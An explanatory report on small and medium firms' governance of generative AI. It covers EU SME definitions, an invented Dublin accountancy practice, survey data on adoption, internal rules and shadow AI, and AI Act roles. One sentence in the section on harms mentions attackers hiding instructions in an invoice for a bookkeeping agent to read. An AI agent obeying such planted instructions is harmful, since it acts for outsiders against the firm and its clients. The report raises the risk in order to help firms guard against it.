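# How Small and Medium Firms Govern Their Use of Generative AI

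## What governing AI means in a firm without specialists

Governing artificial intelligence (AI) in a business means deciding which AI tools staff may use and for what, making sure they follow those decisions, and correcting mistakes made by tools or people. Large companies give this work to lawyers, security staff and compliance officers, but most small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have no such specialists. Many still use generative AI, a term that covers models that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request, and the products built on them. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* reports that 31% of SMEs in seven countries were using it in late 2024. EU law now places duties on firms that use AI, including small ones.

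### What counts as an SME

The EU's legal definition of an SME, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003), is a firm that has fewer than 250 staff and stays within at least one of two financial limits, on turnover or on balance sheet total. Micro and small enterprises are subcategories.

| | Micro | Small | Medium-sized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | under 10 | under 50 | under 250 |
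| Turnover | up to €2 million | up to €10 million | up to €50 million |
| or balance sheet total | up to €2 million | up to €10 million | up to €43 million |

Any entity engaged in economic activity can qualify, whatever its legal form, so a self-employed plumber is an enterprise. Headcount is measured in full-time years of work, so two people who each work half the week count as one. Owner-managers and active partners count as staff, but apprentices and students on vocational training contracts do not. A firm that belongs to a group may have to add the group's figures to its own, so a 30-person subsidiary of a multinational is not an SME. A firm changes class only if it crosses a limit two years in a row.

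In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this definition to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It also added a category for small mid-caps, which are firms too large to be SMEs, with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover up to €150 million or a balance sheet up to €129 million.

Very few SMEs have close to 249 staff. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counted 33.2 million micro and small enterprises in 2024 and only 251,000 medium-sized ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Large enterprises dominate EU economy despite small number* (2025). The micro and small firms employed 80 million people, an average of 2.4 each, and the medium-sized firms employed 24.9 million, an average of 99 each. A manufacturer with 200 staff may well have a personnel department that can take on a new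 rule about AI, but in an SME of average size the rule falls to someone who also has other duties.

### An accountancy practice in Dublin

An accountancy practice in Dublin, invented for this example, has 25 people working full time: two partners who own and run it, twelve qualified accountants, four trainees, four bookkeepers and payroll clerks, two administrators and an office manager. Its turnover is €2.5 million. It is a small enterprise under the EU definition, even if the trainees' contracts count as vocational training and exclude them from the headcount. It has no lawyer or technical staff. An outside IT contractor sets up laptops and user accounts for a monthly fee.

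The practice has about 400 clients, mostly sole traders and small companies, and runs the payroll for 60 of them. Its files hold tax returns, bank details, salaries, medical receipts for tax relief claims, and personal public service numbers, which the Irish state uses to identify people. It uses ordinary software: an office suite for email and documents, an online bookkeeping package, a payroll program and a portal for clients to send papers.

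The practice is fairly large by Irish standards. *Business in Ireland 2023*, from the national statistics office (CSO), counted 401,359 enterprises, of which 96% had fewer than 20 staff. A governance task that is too much work for the practice is probably too much for most Irish firms, although sole traders have nobody else's use of AI to supervise.

The partners know of three uses of AI so far, and nobody has written any rules for them:

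- The accountants draft emails to clients with an assistant built into the office suite.
- Some of them summarise guidance from Revenue, the Irish tax authority, using consumer accounts with a chatbot.
- The office manager screens job applicants with a feature of the online recruitment service where the practice advertises. It scores each CV against the job description and ranks the candidates.

### The forms in which firms meet generative AI

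A chatbot account is the most visible form of generative AI, since somebody signs up, types a request and reads the answer. AI features inside existing software are easier to miss because a supplier can add one in an update without the firm deciding to have it. The practice's email assistant came that way.

An automation is a fixed chain of steps, one of which a model carries out. For example, a client emails a receipt, the model picks out the supplier and the amount, and the bookkeeping package files the entry. An agent carries out a task of several steps by itself, using other software, and works out at least some of the steps as it goes. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), an OECD survey of 2,018 firms, found agents handling bookings, invoices and marketing campaigns, but such uses were rare. About three quarters of the AI users in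 the survey used only off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks, as does the Dublin practice. Its bookkeeping package includes an agent that chases unpaid invoices, but nobody has switched it on.

### Time, knowledge, authority and money

Governance capacity is what a firm has available to set rules on AI, apply them and correct what goes wrong. It has four parts, and a firm can have plenty of one and almost none of another.

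Time is the first resource to run out. In the practice, that time has to come from the office manager, who already handles recruitment, suppliers and the building, and from partners who would otherwise be doing client work. If, for illustration, the office manager can spare two hours a week for 46 weeks, that gives 92 hours a year, or about two and a half working weeks, for everything from reading suppliers' terms to answering colleagues' questions. In a survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 38% of firms named lack of time for training as an obstacle to using digital tools, and 39% named maintenance costs.

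Those percentages come from firms that the OECD reached through online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten, so the respondents are more digital than most small firms. The averages also give each country the same weight, so the 23 Finnish answers count for as much as the 1,376 Japanese ones.

Knowledge is harder to locate because it is spread across several people. In an accounting firm, for example, the partners know their duty of confidentiality to clients, and the accountants can tell good tax advice from bad. The IT contractor knows which settings control an account but knows little about what the accountants type into it. No one at the firm has read the AI Act. Firms in this position look outside for help. Among the OECD's respondents, 32% met their need for digital skills through internet searches, 29% through consultants, 24% through friends and family, and 21% through generative AI.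 A firm that asks a chatbot how to use AI safely needs another way to check the answer.

The owners of an owner-managed firm have plenty of authority to govern its use of AI. Either partner could ban a tool immediately, without a committee meeting. The weakness is that nobody else has this authority. The office manager cannot easily tell a partner to stop pasting client files into a chatbot, and the contractor, who has the technical means to block the site, has no standing to do so unless asked.

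The partners also control the firm's money, which is largely their own because they own the firm. They can use it to buy the knowledge they lack, by paying for a day with a consultant or a better contract. Learning about AI themselves also costs money if it takes time they could bill. If a partner bills an assumed €150 an hour and has clients waiting, twenty hours of reading about AI cost the practice €3,000 in lost fees. The figures are illustrative, but such losses explain why owners put the reading off.

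Cybersecurity practices hint at what happens to governance under these limits. In the same OECD survey, 60% of firms used secure passwords and 57% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Only 12% gave formal security training, and 7% had an outside expert assess them at least once a year. Small firms seem to manage measures they can largely set up once, but skip those that need repeated attention. Much of AI governance needs repeated attention because the tools and how staff use them keep changing.

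### How a large company divides the work

In a large company, different people handle the four parts, and departments hold most of the knowledge. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from a professional association for privacy specialists, draws on a 2024 survey of more than 670 people, only 8% of whom worked in organisations with fewer than 100 staff. When asked which departments had or would have more to do with AI governance, 57% of respondents named privacy, 55% legal and compliance, 53% security, 52% IT and 44% data governance. On average, respondents expected to need 9.8 people for the work over the following year.

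At Mastercard, one of the IAPP's case studies, a core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects. A specialist lawyer joins if a project raises a question about intellectual property. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council of senior leaders, which the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair.

Suppose the Dublin practice wanted to put its chatbot use through the same process. Without a legal department, a partner might read the supplier's terms. Without security staff, someone would have to think to ask the contractor where the data goes. A procurement team would negotiate the price and the contract, but a customer with 25 users mostly accepts the standard terms. The practice also has no one to test how often the summaries are wrong, which data staff would do in a larger firm.

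Many large companies gave AI governance to people who already dealt with personal data. According to the IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance duties. Among survey respondents at ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, the median privacy team had five people in 2026, down from eight a year earlier. A team of five would be a fifth of the Dublin practice. The IAPP expects smaller companies to look for one generalist who covers every specialism, but that makes very little sense for a firm of 25 people, even if it does for one of 800.

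Frimpong and Botchey argue in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* that governance structures mostly assume an organisation already has the formal capacity to run them. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust advice that starts with setting up a committee. Having specialists doesn't guarantee success either. In the IAPP survey, 49% of respondents said a lack of understanding of AI made it harder to govern, 64% said their budget was insufficient, and 35% said AI governance was not represented at senior level. The practice can solve the last problem by putting a partner in charge.

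### How use can do harm

Most of what can go wrong falls under five headings. The first is disclosure of confidential data. Whatever an accountant types into an online chatbot goes to the supplier's computers, and depending on the contract, the supplier may store it, let its staff review it or train future models on it. An accountant who pastes in a client's payroll to find a discrepancy has given the salaries of that client's employees to a third party, with no reliable way to get them back. Among SMEs that did not use generative AI, the OECD found that 52% worried about what happens to information fed into it, though this does not show how often leaks occur.

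Another risk is that somebody relies on wrong output. A language model's false statements can read as smoothly as its true ones. A summary of Revenue guidance might leave out a condition or give last year's threshold. If an accountant bases advice on it, the client may underpay and owe interest and penalties. Checking every summary against the original would catch the error but use up much of the time the summary saved, so people are tempted to check less as the tool comes to seem dependable.

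Unfair decisions about people are harder to notice. A ranking tool may mark applicants down for a gap in employment, including time taken off to raise children, or for a qualification from a country that seldom appears in its training data. The office manager sees only the top of the list and interviews good candidates, and the rejected applicants never learn why. The European Parliament and Council note that harmful bias can also come from the actions of the firms that use a system, so the tool's maker is not always at fault. For example, a job description that asks for a "recent graduate" could push older applicants down the list.

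Rights in generated output are unclear. A picture or text may be too similar to someone else's protected work, and the firm may not own it, since copyright in many countries requires a human author. Lack of ownership hardly matters for a routine client email, but it matters for a logo, which a competitor might be free to copy. In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 70% of firms with off-the-shelf AI tools used them for marketing content, the most common use, so the problem may affect many businesses that think their use is harmless.

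Finally, an AI agent can act before anyone checks its work, whereas a person still reads a model's draft email before it goes out. If the practice switched on the agent in its bookkeeping package, a payment entered against the wrong account could lead the agent to send repeated demands to a client who had already paid. Outsiders can also exploit agents, for instance by hiding instructions in the text of an invoice that the agent will read. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to open, send or pay, and only 13% of the OECD's respondents regularly reviewed even their own staff's access to information.

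### Deployers and providers

The AI Act divides responsibility for an AI system mainly between providers and deployers, and the Digital Omnibus left both definitions unchanged. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority in the course of professional activity. The company that makes and sells the office suite is the email assistant's provider, and the Dublin practice is its deployer.

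Neither definition depends on a firm's size, and a firm's role is determined separately for each system. The practice is a deployer in all three of its present uses. If the partners paid a developer to build a tax chatbot and offered it to clients under the practice's name, the practice would be the provider of that chatbot, even though its staff had written none of the code.

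## What surveys show about adoption and internal rules

In 2025, 20% of EU firms with ten or more staff used some form of AI, up from 8% two years earlier. Rules for using it are much less common. In Austria, where the statistics office asked about both, 30% of firms used AI but only 10% had guidelines for it. Estimates of adoption range from about one small firm in six to four in five, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and in the firms they cover.

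### The OECD's baseline from late 2024

The OECD survey behind the 31% figure is two years old, but it is probably still the most careful count of generative AI use in small firms, because its samples represent the SMEs of each country it covered: Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom. The polling company Ipsos carried out the fieldwork, according to Lane and Ruggiu, who prepared the report. Interviewers spoke to the person with the best overview of the firm's technology, often the owner or manager, in each of more than 5,000 firms. A firm counted as a user if that person or a colleague used generative AI.

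The share of SMEs using generative AI ranged from 24% in Japan to 39% in Germany, and one-person companies were half as likely to use it as the largest SMEs. Firms used it more for simple, one-off tasks than for complex or recurring ones, and more for peripheral activities than for their core business. An owner who uses it only for occasional, minor tasks could reasonably see no need for a policy.

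Only 2% of SMEs prohibited generative AI, and 86% had a neutral or positive attitude towards it. Since 31% used it, about two thirds of SMEs neither used it, as far as the respondent knew, nor prohibited it. Employees at these firms could use a chatbot at work without breaking a rule.

Among the firms that used generative AI, a third or fewer trained their staff, set internal guidelines, or researched copyright, legal and regulatory questions. A third of users would be about 10% of all SMEs, so the share of SMEs with guidelines in late 2024 was probably no higher than that. The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025), a paper for the G7 governments, gives training figures for four of the countries. Employees were taking part in AI training at 29.4% of the SMEs that used generative AI in Canada, 24.0% in Britain, 23.2% in Germany and 11.3% in Japan.

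### Official statistics by firm size

AI adoption has risen quickly since 2023. Every year, statistics offices across the EU ask firms the same questions about technology, and Eurostat publishes the results. Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* (2026) compares the member states. Across the EU, the share of firms using AI was 8% in both 2021 and 2023, 13% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Ireland followed almost the same path and also reached 20%. National figures for 2025 ranged from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

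A firm counts as a user in these statistics if it uses any of eight technologies. They include tools that analyse or generate text, but also speech recognition, machine learning on company data and self-driving vehicles, so the total covers more than generative AI. In 2025 the statisticians added the eighth, the generation of images, video and sound. Without it, the Austrian rate would have been 28.9% instead of 29.9%, so the longer list explains very little of the growth.

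Adoption rises steeply with firm size. The table compares the Austrian results with figures for the OECD countries from *SME AI adoption gap widens*, an article by ICSB, an international small-business association.

| Share of firms using AI | OECD, 2023 | OECD, 2025 | Austria, 2023 | Austria, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10–49 staff) | 7% | 17.5% | 8.9% | 26.2% |
| Medium-sized (50–249) | 13.6% | 29.5% | 16.9% | 44.6% |
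| Large (250 or more) | 30.4% | 52.1% | 35.2% | 68.3% |

ICSB stresses that small firms fell further behind large ones in AI use, and across the OECD the gap did grow from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. But the relative gap narrowed. Large firms were more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023, and three times as likely in 2025. Both measures are valid, but the second fits better with tools that became cheap and easy enough for small firms to try.

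The biggest weakness of the official figures is that they leave out firms with fewer than ten staff, which are the great majority. Data can also be sparse for larger firms. The ESRI, an economic research institute in Dublin, notes that the Irish survey contains few observations for particular groups of SMEs. To fill this gap, its researchers used extra questions on AI in a January 2025 government survey about small firms' demand for credit.

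The official 2025 figures also cover only the first half of the year. EU adoption had risen by about half in the previous twelve months, so the share at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher than 20%.

### The OECD's survey through online platforms

Bianchini and colleagues surveyed firms between late 2025 and early 2026, and 61% said they used AI. In official statistics for 2025, the share was 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized firms. The researchers attributed most of the difference to their sample, which was made up of platform users. Retailers were 42% of respondents, about twice their share of SMEs in the countries surveyed.

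The averages are also fragile because every country is weighted equally. Nine of the twelve countries supplied fewer than 60 firms each, 336 in all, but they account for three quarters of the weight, while Japan's firms account for one twelfth. If one more of the 23 American respondents used AI, the US share would rise by more than four percentage points.

The 61% seems to be a simple share of respondents, because the researchers classified 1,240 AI users, which is 61% of the 2,018 firms. If so, it mostly describes Japanese firms. So does the 76% figure for users with only isolated, off-the-shelf uses, whom the OECD calls "AI novices", since about three quarters of the answers behind it came from Japan. The 76% figure is more believable because it fits the light use that the OECD found in late 2024, but it can't support a precise claim about European firms.

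Among AI users, 70% had what Bianchini and colleagues call an AI strategy, but this doesn't mean they had a policy, because firms were asked how they went about integrating AI. Some 33% described a top-down process, 19% relied on platforms, 14% worked from the bottom up and 3% turned to experts. The accountants in the Dublin practice started using a chatbot on their own, so the practice could answer "bottom-up" and be counted in the 70% without having any written rules.

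### Why the estimates disagree

There are enough surveys of German businesses to show how much the results depend on method. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) uses an establishment panel run by the IAB, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. An establishment is a single workplace, so a company can have several. BIBB (2026), the federal institute for vocational training, used its own panel and asked separately about generative AI and older, "classical" AI. *KI in der Ausbildung bereits häufig im Einsatz* (Risius and Hornickel, 2026) reports answers from personnel managers at 866 firms.

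| Source | Time | Who was in the sample | What counted | Share in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | late 2024 | SMEs, including one-person firms | generative AI, used by the respondent or a colleague | 39% |
| Eurostat, in Statistik Austria | first half of 2025 | firms with 10 or more staff | any of eight AI technologies | 26% |
| Friedrich and Kagerl | 2025 | establishments | generative AI | about 25% |
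| BIBB | 2025 | establishments | generative AI | 27% |
| BIBB | 2025 | establishments | any AI | 31% |
| Risius and Hornickel | autumn 2025 | firms, through personnel managers | AI that the firm currently uses | 49.6% |

The OECD's figure is higher than Eurostat's, even though the OECD survey took place earlier and covered only generative AI. The most likely explanation is the wording of the questions. The OECD counted a firm as a user if one colleague used a chatbot, whereas Eurostat's form covers technologies that the enterprise uses, and an owner may not think of a colleague's chatbot account as the enterprise's technology. Firm size can't explain the gap, because the OECD included one-person firms, which use AI least, and Eurostat included large companies, which use it most.

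Measured adoption also depends on which kinds of AI the question covers. In BIBB's panel, 14% of establishments used only generative AI, 4% used only classical AI and 13% used both. A survey that asked only about classical AI would therefore have found 17% adoption instead of 31%.

Survey answers about AI use depend on what the respondent knows. IAB (2026) treats its count of establishments that use AI as a lower limit, because employees can use AI without their employer's knowledge. It cites a separate study in which 31% of employees in Germany had used AI for work in 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable with a share of establishments, because large employers carry far more weight in a share of employees, but it is still a reason to doubt owners who say their firm doesn't use AI.

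Average adoption also depends on the mix of firm sizes, so a survey with many sole traders will produce a much lower figure than one with few. In the United Kingdom, *One in five small businesses regularly use AI*, from the small-business support network Enterprise Nation, reports use at 34% of one-person businesses and 68% of larger ones. Its headline figure of 21% covers only regular use. Government research puts adoption at around one in six.

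Surveys by companies that sell AI tend to produce the highest adoption rates. Enterprise Nation's *UK SMEs save over half a day a week with AI* (2026) reports research by OpenAI in which only 19% of 1,000 decision-makers at British SMEs said their firm didn't use AI. In a survey of 400 Irish SMEs commissioned by Google and reported by the broadcaster RTÉ, only 20% used no AI for any business task. That share was a third among firms with fewer than ten staff and 7% among those with 50 to 250.

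Education Awards' *Trinity College Dublin and Microsoft Ireland report widening AI skills gap* (2026) gives an even higher figure, 92% of 250 Irish organisations, though some were large. The official Irish figure for 2025 was just over 20%, according to Waterford News' *More than 20% of businesses in Ireland used AI in 2025*.

The companies may have reached their figures without doing anything improper, since "any business task" includes a single email drafted with a chatbot, and owners interested in AI are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. But all three companies profit if owners believe that their competitors have already adopted AI. The official 20% is the safer estimate of how many firms see themselves as using AI, while the commercial figures may be closer to the share of firms where somebody has tried it.

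AI features inside ordinary software add to the confusion. The Dublin practice's email assistant makes it an AI user by the EU definition, but whoever fills in the form has to recognise a button in the email program as AI. The feature that ranks job applicants is even easier to forget because it is on a recruitment website, which the practice does not think of as its own software. A partner who thought only of products bought as AI could answer "no" in good faith, even though another who remembered the chatbot accounts would answer "yes".

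### How many firms have rules and training

Surveys agree more on internal rules than on adoption. Statistik Austria found that 34% of Austrian firms that used AI had guidelines for it. The survey included large companies, but its adoption rates imply that 70% to 80% of the AI users had 10 to 49 staff, so the figure mostly describes small firms. Of the firms with guidelines, 91% covered data protection or the legal framework, and 90% covered IT security.

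German establishments seem slightly less likely to have rules. According to IAB's *Weiterbildung und Regelungen zum Umgang mit der Technologie in Betrieben* (2026), between a fifth and just over a quarter of establishments with generative AI had rules for it, and about the same share offered training. More than half had no rules and no plans to write any. Together with the OECD's "a third or fewer", this suggests that between a fifth and a third of the smaller firms that use AI have some written rules. Survey answers about rules are probably more reliable than answers about adoption, because an owner can more easily tell whether the firm has guidelines than whether its software contains AI.

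These figures show only that rules exist. A single line in a staff handbook could count as a guideline, and the surveys do not measure whether anybody reads it. They may also miss unwritten rules. In a firm of four people, a spoken instruction such as "never put a client's name into ChatGPT" may work well, and the owner may still tell an interviewer that the firm has no guidelines.

Definitions matter even more for figures on training. In Austria, 83% of AI-using firms gave their employees access to AI training, about three times the highest rate in the OECD's four countries. But for 94% of those firms, the training included self-study or learning from colleagues. Only 56% of them ran in-house courses and 37% brought in an outside company, or about 46% and 31% of all AI-using firms.

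If one accountant in the Dublin practice shows another how to summarise guidance from Revenue, that could count as training in the Austrian survey. But a partner asked in the OECD interview whether employees "currently participate in training related to AI" would probably answer "no".

### Whether small firms lag because they are small

Small firms are more likely than large ones to lack formal AI training. In the Irish survey by Trinity College and Microsoft, 15% of SMEs had none, against 6% of large organisations, according to Education Awards. Small firms may also be less likely to have written rules on AI.

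Size may not be the cause, however. Large firms also use AI more intensively. In Austria, 46% of the large firms that used AI applied it to data analysis, compared with 25% of all firms that used AI. Adoption also varies by sector. In Austria, 80% of firms in information and communications technology used AI, but only 15% of construction firms did. A sole trader has no staff to write rules for, and a software company with 300 users has far more reason to write them than a builder who occasionally uses a chatbot to draft a quote.

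To separate these influences, a researcher would have to compare small and large firms in the same sector that use AI for similar purposes. Such comparisons exist for adoption. IAB's *Determinanten der Wahrscheinlichkeit, generative KI im Betrieb zu nutzen* (2026) shows, for example, that establishments less than five years old were 14 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than those over 25 years old, with other characteristics held constant. Bianchini and colleagues found in their Japanese responses that small and medium-sized firms were more likely to use AI than the self-employed, even after controlling for sector, age and digital maturity.

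Neither analysis covers rules, so it is unknown whether a small firm is less likely to have a policy than a large one in the same sector with the same use of AI. Researchers could probably find out for Austria, because the statistics office asked the same firms about their size, sector, AI technologies and guidelines, and lists the survey in its catalogue of data for researchers.

A simple comparison of small and large firms would probably overstate the effect of size on whether firms have AI rules, since firms that use AI little have little to regulate. Size probably still makes some difference, because writing a policy takes about as many hours for a firm of 25 people as for one of 250, and the smaller firm has a tenth of the staff to share the work.

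### What holds firms back

Most research on barriers is about adoption. The OECD read a list of possible reasons to SMEs that did not use generative AI and asked whether they agreed with each. The most common reason, at 57%, was that generative AI did not suit their work. Concern about copyright, legal or regulatory issues was second, at 54%, and worry about what happens to information fed into the models was third. Half said their employees lacked the skills.

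Austrian firms answered very differently. Among those without AI, 77% had never considered using it, 15% mentioned a lack of expertise, and 11% each mentioned data protection and legal uncertainty. Most of the difference comes from the survey method, since a firm that has never thought about AI can still agree with a statement that an interviewer reads out. If only the Austrian firms that had considered AI gave reasons, as appears to be the case, then about 64% of those firms lacked expertise and 48% had concerns about data protection. These shares are close to the OECD's results, so these worries seem to matter mainly to firms that have considered buying AI.

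The main obstacle also varies by country, according to the OECD paper for the G7. Canadian and British firms most often said that generative AI was unsuited to their work, Japanese firms that they lacked the skills, and German firms that clients would not approve. An accountancy practice might well share the German firms' fear. Written rules could ease it, because the partners could show a client exactly which data they keep out of AI tools.

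Firms that have already adopted AI face other problems. Germany's state development bank, KfW (2026), lists shortages of skilled staff and time, poor data, and doubts about the security and reliability of AI systems. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), adds that many SMEs struggle to choose uses for AI, judge the returns and manage the risks, which can keep them from moving beyond pilot projects.

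Training shows how a small firm's limits make governance harder. The OECD paper points out that an SME pays more per worker to train its staff and finds it harder to release them from work that brings in revenue. Some owners also fear that a competitor will hire away the people they have trained. If the Dublin practice sent its two administrators on a one-day course, only people with client work to do would be left to answer the phone.

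Few researchers have asked firms directly why they have no rules. The closest evidence comes from Bianchini and colleagues, who asked firms which government support would most help them digitalise. Direct financial aid was the most common answer, at 64%, while 35% wanted simpler regulations and 23% wanted guides, templates or tools for dealing with new digital rules. Only 13% said difficulty understanding and obeying digital laws was an obstacle to using digital tools, far fewer than cited costs or lack of time.

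All twelve countries in the survey had public programmes to support digitalisation, but 65% of the firms that had not benefited from one did not know about them. A government that publishes a good AI template for small firms therefore also has to make sure they know about it.

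## Finding the AI that staff already use without approval

Before a firm can write rules for AI, it has to find out which AI tools its staff already use, and owners often don't know. In two recent surveys, more than half of American employees said they used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. This is usually called shadow AI, after "shadow IT", which is staff using software that the IT department doesn't know about.

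### Four situations with one name

Definitions of shadow AI usually assume that a firm has some way of approving tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on detection software, quotes Silic and colleagues' definition, "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". In a firm without rules, all use is unapproved but breaks no rule. Nobody at the Dublin practice approved the chatbot accounts or objected to them.

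The term covers at least four situations:

- Someone uses a tool that the firm has banned.
- Someone uses a tool that the firm has never made a decision about.
- A manager knows that someone uses an unapproved tool and lets it continue.
- A supplier adds an AI feature to software that the firm approved earlier for other reasons.

Using a banned tool is probably the rarest kind of unapproved use in small firms, since the OECD found that only 2% of SMEs prohibited generative AI. Having no rules is much more common. Half of American employees told the Pew Research Center that their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged chatbots, and 8% said their employer discouraged them. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey by the cybersecurity news site Cybernews in which 10% of employees said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, 23% said it had no policy and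 16% didn't know whether it had one.

Managers often know that their staff use unapproved AI tools. In the Cybernews survey, 59% of employees used such tools, and 57% of those users said their direct manager knew and supported it. This means about a third of all the employees used unapproved tools with a manager's support, and about a quarter used them without it.

AI features inside approved software are the hardest to classify. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists both these features and personal accounts as things that make AI use harder for an organisation to see. But an employee who clicks a new "summarise" button in the firm's email program has no reason to think it needs permission.

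How a firm should respond to unapproved AI use depends on why the tool is unapproved. Discipline makes sense only if the firm has banned the tool and told staff so. If nobody has considered the tool, the firm needs to decide whether to allow it. If a manager already tolerates it, the manager should put that permission in writing. If the AI is a new feature in software the firm already uses, somebody has to check the settings.

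### What the surveys counted

Three much-quoted surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. *Shadow AI found in 35% of small businesses using AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports a survey of 1,150 business leaders in four countries by Pax8, a marketplace that sells AI and cloud software to small businesses through IT service providers. In *AI Breaking Historic Link Between Revenue Growth and Headcount for SMBs*, Pax8 advises those providers that finding shadow AI at their existing clients is one of the quickest routes to revenue. The freelance marketplace Upwork published its survey results in *Your employees' hidden AI habits that put your business at risk* and recommends hiring freelance AI specialists. The Cybernews release quotes a software executive who urges companies to provide secure, approved tools.

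The fourth is the Irish survey by Trinity College Dublin and Microsoft, published in full as *AI Economy in Ireland 2026* (2026). Senior leaders answered on behalf of their organisations.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax8, 2026 | leaders of small and mid-sized firms that use AI | the firm discovered AI without official approval in the past six months | 35% |
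| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed adults in the US | the respondent uses AI tools the employer hasn't approved | 59% |
| Upwork, March–April 2026 | full-time staff among 2,400 US workers | the respondent uses unapproved AI tools at work | 55% |
| Trinity College Dublin, winter 2025–26 | leaders of organisations that ban public AI tools | staff use those tools anyway | 39% |

The two employee surveys found similar results, but neither is specific to small firms. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "approved" meant, so someone whose employer has never mentioned AI could reasonably answer either way. A global study of 48,000 people, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, used a narrower question, and 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies.

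Little independent research separates small firms from large ones, but Trinity's results allow a rough comparison. Staff used free or public AI tools at about 85% of organisations with a turnover below €40 million and 76% of larger ones. The smaller organisations were less likely to ban such tools (8% against 18%), so more of their use was permitted.

The Trinity figures need careful reading. The report gives its sample as 250 organisations, but its percentages for bans fit a base of 300 and imply that only 31 had a ban and 24 had no clear rule. It also says that 93% of organisations allow public tools, but the correct figure is 82%. The 93% is the share of those permissive organisations whose staff use the tools.

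*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) surveyed firms more like the Dublin practice. Nearly all its respondents were German tax advisers, and their firms had a median of nine employees. More than two thirds of firms with up to three employees reported never using generative AI, compared with 39% of firms with more than eleven. Three quarters of the respondents were self-employed, so the answers come largely from owners and may miss some use by staff.

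### Whether a high discovery rate means more shadow AI

Pax8's 35% is an overall figure, and the rate differed widely between countries. Among firms that used AI, 55% in Sweden had discovered shadow AI, compared with 42% in the United States, 24% in the United Kingdom and 19% in Germany. Swedish staff may use more unapproved AI, or Swedish firms may be better at finding it.

The American figures suggest that many firms miss unapproved AI use. If each person in a ten-person firm has a one-in-four chance of using AI without a manager's support, as in the Cybernews survey, and colleagues decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is 0.75 to the power of ten, or about 6%. The real share of firms with no unapproved use must be higher, because colleagues influence each other and some jobs involve little computer work. But it was probably far below the 58% of American firms that reported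 finding none.

Pax8 also asked firms that build their own AI tools whether those tools go through a formal, documented review. In Sweden 45% said yes, in the United States 36% and in the United Kingdom 23%, the same order as their rates of discovering unapproved AI. That fits the idea that firms with better controls find more. However, firms in Sweden and the United States also built far more AI, so there was more to find. Germany doesn't fit this explanation well, because its review rate was no lower than the United Kingdom's but its discovery rate was lower.

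Trinity's survey is a better test because leaders could answer "don't know". Only 1% of organisations with a formal AI policy were unsure whether staff used public tools, compared with 29% of those that had only planned a policy. Those with a policy also reported more use, at 92% against 63%. Some of that difference is probably because their leaders know more about what staff use, but organisations that use a lot of AI also have more reason to write a policy.

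Discovery rates therefore seem to reflect how well firms detect shadow AI at least as much as how much staff use it. They shouldn't be used to rank countries, and an owner who has found no shadow AI shouldn't conclude that staff aren't using it. To separate detection from use, a researcher would have to question employees anonymously and compare their answers with their employers'.

### Why staff do it, and what it means

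The most obvious reason staff use unapproved AI tools is that they save time. Upwork describes people with too many emails and deadlines who discover that a chatbot can summarise a report in seconds. Another reason is that employers' own tools fall short. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees had approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs.

Some people need AI more than their employer realises. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some of the eight participants whose companies disallowed generative AI admitted using it secretly. One described how awkward it was to press a series of buttons to find a colleague's chat message while everyone in the meeting waited. Another, who sometimes had colleagues reporting to them, had "turned a blind eye" when people used AI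 responsibly and their work improved.

Many employees also keep their AI use quiet. In EisnerAmper's *SURVEY* (2025), a poll of American desk workers with degrees, 84% of managers said their teams used AI, but only 41% of employees told their manager or asked permission first. In the global study of 48,000 people, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI.

Security specialists treat shadow AI mainly as a data leak risk. Three quarters of the shadow AI users in the Cybernews survey admitted sharing possibly sensitive information, most often employee data, customer data or internal documents. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

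Upwork argues that employees who use AI without approval are curious people whom the firm should support. In its survey, 68% of full-time staff wanted more help from their organisation to experiment with AI. Owners can also learn from this unapproved use which tasks staff find slow enough to look for a tool.

Unapproved use of AI can both leak data and reveal a problem with the firm's existing tools. If a payroll clerk pastes salaries into a chatbot to find a discrepancy, the firm has disclosed confidential data, but it has also learned that its payroll program is bad at finding discrepancies. The leak is more urgent, but if the partners address only that, the clerk will still have the discrepancy to find next month. Firms looking for shadow AI should therefore ask staff both what data they entered and what task they were trying to do.

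### IBM's figure of $670,000

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none. Articles about shadow AI often present this $670,000 difference as the amount it adds to the cost of a breach.

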